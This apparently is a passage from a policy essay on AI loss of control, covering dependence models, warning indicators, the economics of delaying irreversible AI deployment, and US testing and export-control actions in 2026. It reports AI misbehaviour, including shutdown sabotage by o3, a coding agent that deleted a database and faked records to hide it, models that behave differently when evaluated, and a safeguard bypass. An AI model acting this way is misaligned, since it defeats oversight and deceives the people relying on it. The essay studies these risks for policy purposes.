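Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict. The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues based it on the figure that the US government used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

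Many frightening incidents would not be points of no return. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control of one part of a system and still achieve their larger goals, although a local failure sometimes spreads to the whole. For example, a government might lose control of an AI system that manages its tax records and still be able to replace it.

The taxonomy is less helpful for recognising a point of no return in advance. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure both how severe an event was and how hard it would be to stop. They had too little information to estimate the second separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both. Their chart therefore cannot show an event that does little damage at first but is impossible to undo, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights. They also left gradual disempowerment out of the study because it is so uncertain.

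Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when people lost control. They expect society eventually to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. Only a trigger would be missing, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. They think good safeguards could prevent a loss of control for as long as people maintained them, so even the state of vulnerability would not be a point of no return.

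### Forgetting how to manage without AI

People who had forgotten how to work without AI might be unable to switch it off safely. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of this kind of dependence. In the model, H is people's own ability and D is the share of work they delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Ability changes over time according to this equation:

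dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the first part of the equation, people learn at a rate set by α, but only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster if they already have some ability. The small constant ε = 0.01 allows for education that can help someone start from nothing. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at a rate set by β and increases with delegation. In another equation, people delegate more when AI's ability, K, exceeds their own and when other people are delegating too.

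The authors simulated 100 people, assuming that AI could do about 70 percent of their tasks and was unavailable 5 percent of the time. As AI became more capable, human ability fell slowly and then collapsed:

| AI ability (K) | Average human ability (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues put the critical threshold for K at about 0.85, and changing their assumptions moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. To estimate K for real models, they divided AI's scores on four benchmarks by those of human experts. By that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023. If they are right, AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago, before anyone had proposed that it existed. They acknowledge that benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work.

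There is good evidence that people lose skills when a machine does the work. In one study that Park and colleagues cite, students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than others on exams without it. In another, doctors became 21 percent less likely to find precancerous growths without AI after using it for 12 weeks. There is much less evidence for a threshold beyond which skills suddenly collapse, which Park and colleagues describe as a hypothesis. They fitted the forgetting rate in each of four fields to a single observed decline, which cannot test whether their equation has the right shape. Their model also matches school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but those scores could have changed for many other reasons.

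The claim that dependence is irreversible has a mathematical problem. Park and colleagues say that recovery from near-zero ability takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But if people stopped using AI completely, D would be zero, and solving the equation shows that ability would rise from zero to one half in about 4.6/α. This is more than 20 times faster because people learn more quickly once they regain a little skill. The number of years depends on α, which they estimated only from the school scores.

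People in the model stay dependent on AI because it remains better at the work than they are, so they keep delegating to it. This kind of dependence is therefore closer to a political problem than to a permanent loss of human ability. A rule could force people to practice some of the work themselves, but it would need to be quite strict. When the simulated people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, their average ability almost doubled, but only to about 0.3.

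### A single point or a rising cost

Most of these changes would happen gradually. Chips spread a few at a time, skills fade over years, and companies gain influence with each election. Kokotajlo himself accepted that people's loss of influence might take several years and might already have begun. It is therefore reasonable to object that changing course gets steadily harder without ever reaching a point of no return.

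This describes the ten pathways that Barnett rates as difficult or reversible well. But a rising cost still creates a deadline if there is a limit to what governments will pay. Suppose that restraining AI would cost $100 billion today, that the cost doubles every year, and that governments would pay up to $1 trillion. They would have a little over three years to act. If a disaster made them willing to pay $4 trillion, they would gain only two more years.

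The deadline in this example depends on politics as well as technology, and it can move later or earlier. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also encourages people to wait for a disaster to change governments' minds. One AI chief executive told Russell that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and saw such a disaster as the best case. A disaster would help only if it came early enough and left people able to respond.

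The objection is much weaker for Barnett's five nearly irreversible pathways. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model that runs on a few chips, a larger budget will not get all the copies back. Barnett describes a RAND report that explores shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses, to stop AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown. Even these measures might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

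The release of a model at least has a definite date. People could still fail to recognise the release as a point of no return when it happens, because they might not yet know how dangerous the model is.

### Warning signs

Barnett concludes that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a model is capable enough to set off dangerous AI development by itself.

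The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is more hopeful about early warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that American intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. They distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. Their seven indicators are:

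- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing a goal that training taught incorrectly;
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

All seven have reportedly appeared already in some form. In one set of experiments by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

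The paper also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviour appears only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. The paper's chart marks a threshold beyond which only destructive measures could restore systems to safety. The paper takes no position on which level the world has reached.

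Officials could find these levels hard to use. The coding agent that deleted a live database also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide what it had done, and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three of their indicators in this incident. It also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it fits much of the description of Level 4, but it was isolated and quickly contained, so it seems closer to Level 2. Stix and colleagues do not count the same incident as loss of control.

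The think tank's proposal also only partly answers Barnett. Its indicators track how models behave, so they would give little warning of smuggled chips, cheaper training methods or a breakdown in relations between the United States and China. They are mainly relevant to the three of Barnett's fifteen pathways that involve dangerous models. Even there, good test results could be misleading. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research which found that models acted covertly less often when they knew they were being evaluated.

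Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that AI could escape control in ways nobody has foreseen, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. Their indicators could still justify an investigation or tighter safeguards, but a government could not use them to conclude that it had plenty of time left.

Barnett makes a stronger case about thresholds than about warning signs in general. Governments could count the chips outside large data centres and measure how much compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Park and colleagues point to research showing that some complex systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a sudden change, and propose looking for similar signs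 in the skills of people who rely on AI.

Doctors cannot say at what blood pressure reading a particular patient will have a stroke, but they can still treat high blood pressure because they have records of what happened to millions of earlier patients. Nobody has comparable records for the arrival of advanced AI, so governments would have to decide which readings were too high without having seen what followed them before.

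## Whether irreversibility justifies acting before the evidence is in

A government that cannot tell which warning signs matter can restrict AI now or let development continue until it knows more. The step that may be irreversible is usually building or releasing a system, so a government that restricts AI before the evidence is in is choosing to wait. It needs a way to judge the value of waiting, and economists developed one in the 1970s in studies of wilderness and forests.

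### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer wants to build on wild land. If the government refuses this year, it can still agree next year, but once the developer has built, nobody can restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this difference counts in favour of preservation whenever people may later learn more about what the land is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then pick the option with the best total. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible choices too often, even if they care only about average results.

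An irreversible choice should therefore clear a higher bar, and quasi-option value measures how much higher. The OECD defines it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Let V be the net value of going ahead, which nobody yet knows, and let 0 be the value of never going ahead. E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

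Quasi-option value = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

Let V be the value of going ahead compared with not going ahead. Someone who learns V before deciding will go ahead only if it is positive, and so can expect E[max(V, 0)]. Someone who knows only its average can expect max(E[V], 0), which is never more, because the first person could always ignore what they learned.

In an invented example, going ahead with an AI system now yields 100 if the system is safe and loses 900 if it is not, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is not. The expected value is 0 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900). Waiting a year costs 10 but reveals the truth, so the planner can then go ahead only if the system is safe. Waiting is worth 80 (0.9 × 100 − 10), and the quasi-option value is 90. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

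| Situation | Going ahead now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and waiting reveals the truth | 0 | 80 | Wait |
| People can undo the harm, at a loss of 50 | 85 | 80 | Go ahead |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 0 | −10 | Go ahead |
| Waiting costs 95 instead of 10 | 0 | −5 | Go ahead |

Waiting is justified only if the harm would be permanent or very expensive to undo, the delay teaches people something, and the delay does not cost too much. In this example, going ahead is better if undoing the harm costs less than 100 or if delay costs more than 90. The limit on delay follows a rule for business investment from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980), that a business should go ahead only when deferring costs more than the information is worth.

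Waiting can be worthwhile even if research reveals little. If a year of research had only a one-in-five chance of catching a dangerous system and never flagged a safe one as dangerous, waiting would still be worth 8. But the risk of permanent harm does not always justify delay. If the chance of harm were 1 percent, going ahead would be worth 90 and waiting 89.

According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, the general result holds more widely than most economists recognised, but it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

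People disagree about every number in the example when it is applied to AI, but it is still useful for judging a particular pause. A year in which nobody does safety research, or in which companies ignore the results, belongs in the row where we learn nothing by waiting. By Amodei's account, so does the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

### Learning from time or learning from use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

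People in the model learn simply because time passes, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous and assume that a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

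The best policy under these assumptions is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage, and then speed up. The paper's illustration assumes that damage is one to five times an industry's output and that half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. In that case, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

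Faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the possible damage also grows faster and because the technology will be worth so much later that a short delay loses little by comparison. When the damage is small relative to the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt it more quickly.

The 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The figures also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so early adopters would gain little even without any danger. If it started out twice as productive, about a quarter of industries would adopt it immediately under the formula for the 2.6 percent case. The model cannot describe an intelligence explosion because it requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the illustration.

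The model's finding about companies is less sensitive to these numbers. Because a company bears only part of the damage it may cause, it adopts the technology too early. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media companies. A tax set separately for each industry could correct both problems, whereas a uniform tax would slow adoption without changing the order. If regulators could not set separate taxes, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it had proved relatively safe, though they would need to know roughly which industries those were.

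Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that waiting is enough to gain knowledge. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had earlier assumed the same, with information arriving whether or not anyone developed the land. Gans calls learning of this kind "lab learning" and thinks it works well for products such as medicines and building materials. But a laboratory cannot show how students will change their habits once all of them have AI. In Gans's model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that uses it.

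If people can reverse adoption, learning from use is a reason to go faster. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3 in each. Suppose too that the later period counts for nine tenths as much as the earlier one. Without learning, a planner should reject AI if the chance of harm is above 33 percent. With learning from use, a full trial is worthwhile even if the chance of harm is as high as about 49 percent, because the planner can stop after one bad period.

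If people cannot reverse adoption, optimists should slow down, while some pessimists should still try AI on a limited scale. A planner who thinks the expected benefits and harms are exactly equal should adopt AI in half the economy, which gives an even chance of discovering any harm while half the economy can still avoid it. (These figures follow from the model's equations. Two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips and would give different ones.)

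The case for a trial on half the economy, which sounds reckless, depends heavily on how much small trials reveal. If using AI in 1 percent of schools would reveal most of what there is to learn, nobody would need to try it in half of them. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention experiments in a few industries as possible future work, so the two models are easier to combine than their conclusions suggest.

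Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's result as turning the precautionary argument "on its head" and leaving no reason to delay. That overstates the result, since even in Gans's model an optimist should delay when adoption is irreversible. Gans is also mainly concerned with familiar harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and weak cybersecurity. Using AI tutors is a sensible way to find out whether they help children, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. Both models also concern the adoption of AI, so they are of little use for assessing dangers that arise during development.

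### How much risk of extinction growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, while at 2 or more, satisfaction approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can exceed.

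In Jones's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year people use it. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, roughly six times their annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. In the model, people should stop using AI when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

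With a coefficient of 1, people should stop after 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold, and there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start, because the ratio at which they should stop is then 5 and they are already above it.

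Jones's richer model has a single risk of extinction at the moment when people start using AI. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For anyone with a coefficient of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, justifies far more risk because the ceiling on satisfaction applies to consumption, not to extra years of life.

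Jones disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about what faster growth implies. In Jones's simplest model, faster growth makes AI more attractive because the yearly risk stays the same however fast the economy grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the damage increases with the technology's abilities, which is closer to what people who want a slowdown worry about.

Jones's calculations also leave out option value, because nobody in the models learns anything and safety research never reduces the risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden extended the simple model to include safety progress during a pause, and in a corrected version of that analysis, some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also simplifies by treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people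 would consider extinction much worse, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

### When delay is irreversible too

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also argues against long delays because superintelligence could extend people's lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people intended might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Anyone who died during a pause would lose that chance permanently. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

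Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

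People could also launch advanced AI later, after more safety research. Bostrom's basic timing model weighs the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe against the yearly chance of dying before the launch. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, the chance that everyone will die is still about 19 percent at launch.

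The model overstates the harm of short delays. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. With a death rate close to the real one, and allowing for the ageing of people alive today, the same formula would delay the launch until the risk fell to about 7 percent. Falling to that level from 20 percent would take roughly a decade instead of eight months. In Bostrom's other versions of the model, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it.

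Bostrom advises moving quickly until a sufficiently capable system exists, then being ready to pause, probably for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. Researchers could learn much more from the actual system than from its predecessors, so a pause at that stage would have more option value and improve safety more than an earlier one. But Bostrom notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A pause that began only after someone had built a dangerous model might also come too late if the model could escape or be stolen before its release.

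#### Replies to Bostrom

Much of the argument depends on counting only people alive now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns, in an opening note to its online version, that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. Bostrom's own 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. For example, if humanity could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay.

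In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that society should not base its decisions on the interests of existing people alone. A defender answered that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, giving little weight to people in distant millennia and relatively little to people in other countries. That describes politics fairly, but it does not show that governments are right to take this view.

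Even people who care only about themselves may disagree with Bostrom if they think the risk is high or would fall quickly with safety research. On Bostrom's account, older people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. But Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, describes the danger of being killed by AI before reaching 65 and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

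Medicine may not need superintelligence either. Bostrom accepts that if other research, or less capable AI, produced effective treatments for ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer, perhaps 50 years. This is a good reason to exempt medical AI from a slowdown wherever that is safe, because every disease cured in the meantime reduces the harm of waiting.

#### Losing a lead

A country or company that waits may also lose its lead to a less careful rival, perhaps permanently. In the example with an expected value of 0, suppose a rival might launch the same untested system during the year of waiting. If the rival's success would benefit everyone as much as one's own, waiting is still better unless the chance of such a launch is above 89 percent, because the rival's system is no more dangerous than one's own would have been. If the rival's success would be as bad for others as one's own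 would have been good, that threshold falls to 30 percent. The strength of the argument from competition therefore depends on what the rival would do with a safe system, as well as on how likely it is to finish first.

Bostrom lists other ways in which a pause could do lasting damage. It could push AI development into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, leading to explosive progress once it ended. A temporary moratorium could also become permanent. The value of waiting comes from being able to go ahead later, so a ban that nobody could ever lift would destroy option value, as a reckless launch would.

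### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is in. Under its mild form, which governments endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter form forbids an activity that might cause such damage until its supporters show that it is safe. A 2025 statement came close to the stricter form by calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

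The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous, is that the strict form of the precautionary principle can forbid every course of action. Building superintelligence might kill everyone. Banning it might prevent medical advances that would have saved lives, or leave the technology to a country that ignored the ban. Nobody can prove that either choice is safe, so applying the principle consistently rules out both. People who think it gives clear advice have usually applied it to only one of the choices.

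Looking only at the worst case does not solve this problem. Without a rival, the worst loss in the example is 900 from going ahead and 10 from waiting, so waiting is clearly the cautious choice. If a rival might launch the untested system in the meantime, either choice could end in a loss of at least 900. A planner then has to estimate how likely each disaster is, which supporters of strict precaution hoped to avoid.

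A narrower version of the argument avoids the objection. When the probabilities are very uncertain, governments can still give extra weight to irreversible harm, provided they do the same for any irreversible harm from delay. This usually favours a short pause over releasing a dangerous model, because a government can end a pause but cannot recall a model that people have copied. It gives much less support to an indefinite ban with no research programme and no conditions for lifting it.

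Governments can also do a good deal without stopping AI development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid-19. The calculation depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which is hard to know in advance.

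Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Their case is easiest to accept for measures such as tracking AI chips or hiring technical experts, because these delay few of AI's benefits and governments can abandon them if the danger turns out to be small. An immediate halt to AI development needs much stronger evidence, both that the danger is serious and that people would use the time to reduce it.

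## Whether governments have the staff, powers and plans they would need

A government that hires experts and tracks chips keeps its options open only if the experts can examine the strongest models and some official has the power to act on their findings in time. In 2026 the American government showed that it could restrict a frontier model within hours, but it acted on thin evidence and its own testers had little influence. Britain's testers have more resources but cannot order a company to do anything. The European Union has real legal powers, but they took more than five years to put in place.

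### The American testing centre

The main US government office for testing frontier models is a small centre in the Department of Commerce. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. It changed its name again in autumn 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

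The rest of the government has had little warning of new capabilities. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives an example from spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks by themselves. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

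CAISI has about $15 million for 2026: $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. Everyone who has published an estimate thinks it needs much more. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, put the figure near $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The most ambitious plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which would also let the centre's director send urgent warnings directly to the president.

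| | Cost per year | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2026 | $15 million | The centre's current work |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier models, including Chinese ones |
| Institute for Progress, minimum | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| Institute for Progress, full | $84 million | All the work on readiness that the 2025 AI Action Plan gives the centre |
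| Obernolte | Close to $100 million | The centre's needs in general |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Testing, research, emergency warnings and a highly secure computing facility |

These figures come from people who want a bigger centre, and the Institute for Progress checked its staffing estimates against those of the British institute, so the estimates are not fully independent. The figures also cover different things. Under the Institute for Progress's formula, less than $6 million of the $84 million would pay for computing. The Federation of American Scientists wants a special facility because some tests require the model's weights, and a government office that stored the weights of several frontier models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The facility could be modest, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips.

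Congress is unlikely to provide anything close to these sums soon. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Obernolte's draft bill would have authorised $100 million but stalled over a separate provision that would override state laws. A narrower bill would raise the budget only to $20 million, because a House procedural rule stops legislators from authorising more. The bill would also write the centre's duties into law, which might matter more than the extra money.

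#### Losing independence

Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety in mid-2026. But no company or federal agency is legally required to listen to the centre, and the White House has repeatedly intervened in its work. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

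In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them.

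Five months later the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This could help test results reach people with the power to act on them. But political staff could also put pressure on the testers, and outsiders would find that hard to detect without published reports.

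#### A voluntary system with a narrow threshold

The executive order was a compromise. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House shelved a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The draft would have asked companies to submit their most capable models up to 90 days before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that, after industry representatives complained of delays, the final version cut this to 30 days.

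Under the order that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

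The tests measure only a model's ability in cyber operations, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen or automate AI research might never count as "covered". CAISI tests for some other dangers, but the order's section on frontier models doesn't mention CAISI. The White House finished designing the voluntary system in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

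### The June restriction

The government used a much stronger power ten days after Trump signed the order. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence.

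The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards that led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

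Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reports that the abilities described in Amazon's report were, "by all accounts", not cutting-edge. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after a review by the Commerce Department (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

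#### Evidence and process

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people close to the president, including his adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

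There is a reasonable defence of the order. Four days later, in a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member argued that American officials had acted urgently on a security flaw with the legislation they had. The order was also reversible. If officials believed Fable could help criminals attack power stations, suspending it unnecessarily for 18 days was a much smaller mistake than leaving it online.

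That argument justifies a short suspension while somebody checks the evidence, but not skipping a quick check beforehand. CAISI could probably have found out in a day or two whether weaker models that anyone could already use would do the same thing, which was the most important question. Anthropic says that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks. Companies would also have less reason to share minor findings if each one might lead to a recall.

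Export controls are also poorly suited to some of the worst dangers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The directive stopped public access only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and had no way to separate Americans from foreigners. It could not have recalled published weights. It also left American employees free to use the models inside the company, so it would not have stopped a dangerous model from speeding up AI research there.

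Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the Trump administration's stumbles on AI policy over the past two years illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, blames cuts to federal agencies, contradictory attitudes to regulation and the influence of outside interests (*Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

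Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could still be fast. For example, a law could allow an immediate one-week suspension, but require the government to share its evidence with the company within two days and obtain a technical review before extending the order.

### The White House accord

The next major American measure relied on companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers:

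1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The first layer applies during training, so the accord covers a stage that rules on finished products miss. Requiring several independent checks is also sensible, because one team can overlook or hide a problem. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new legal requirements. The government also receives no report from any of the four layers, so if a board committee ignored an auditor's warning, officials might never hear about it.

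The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Signatories disagree about how soon this is needed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### British expertise without legal power

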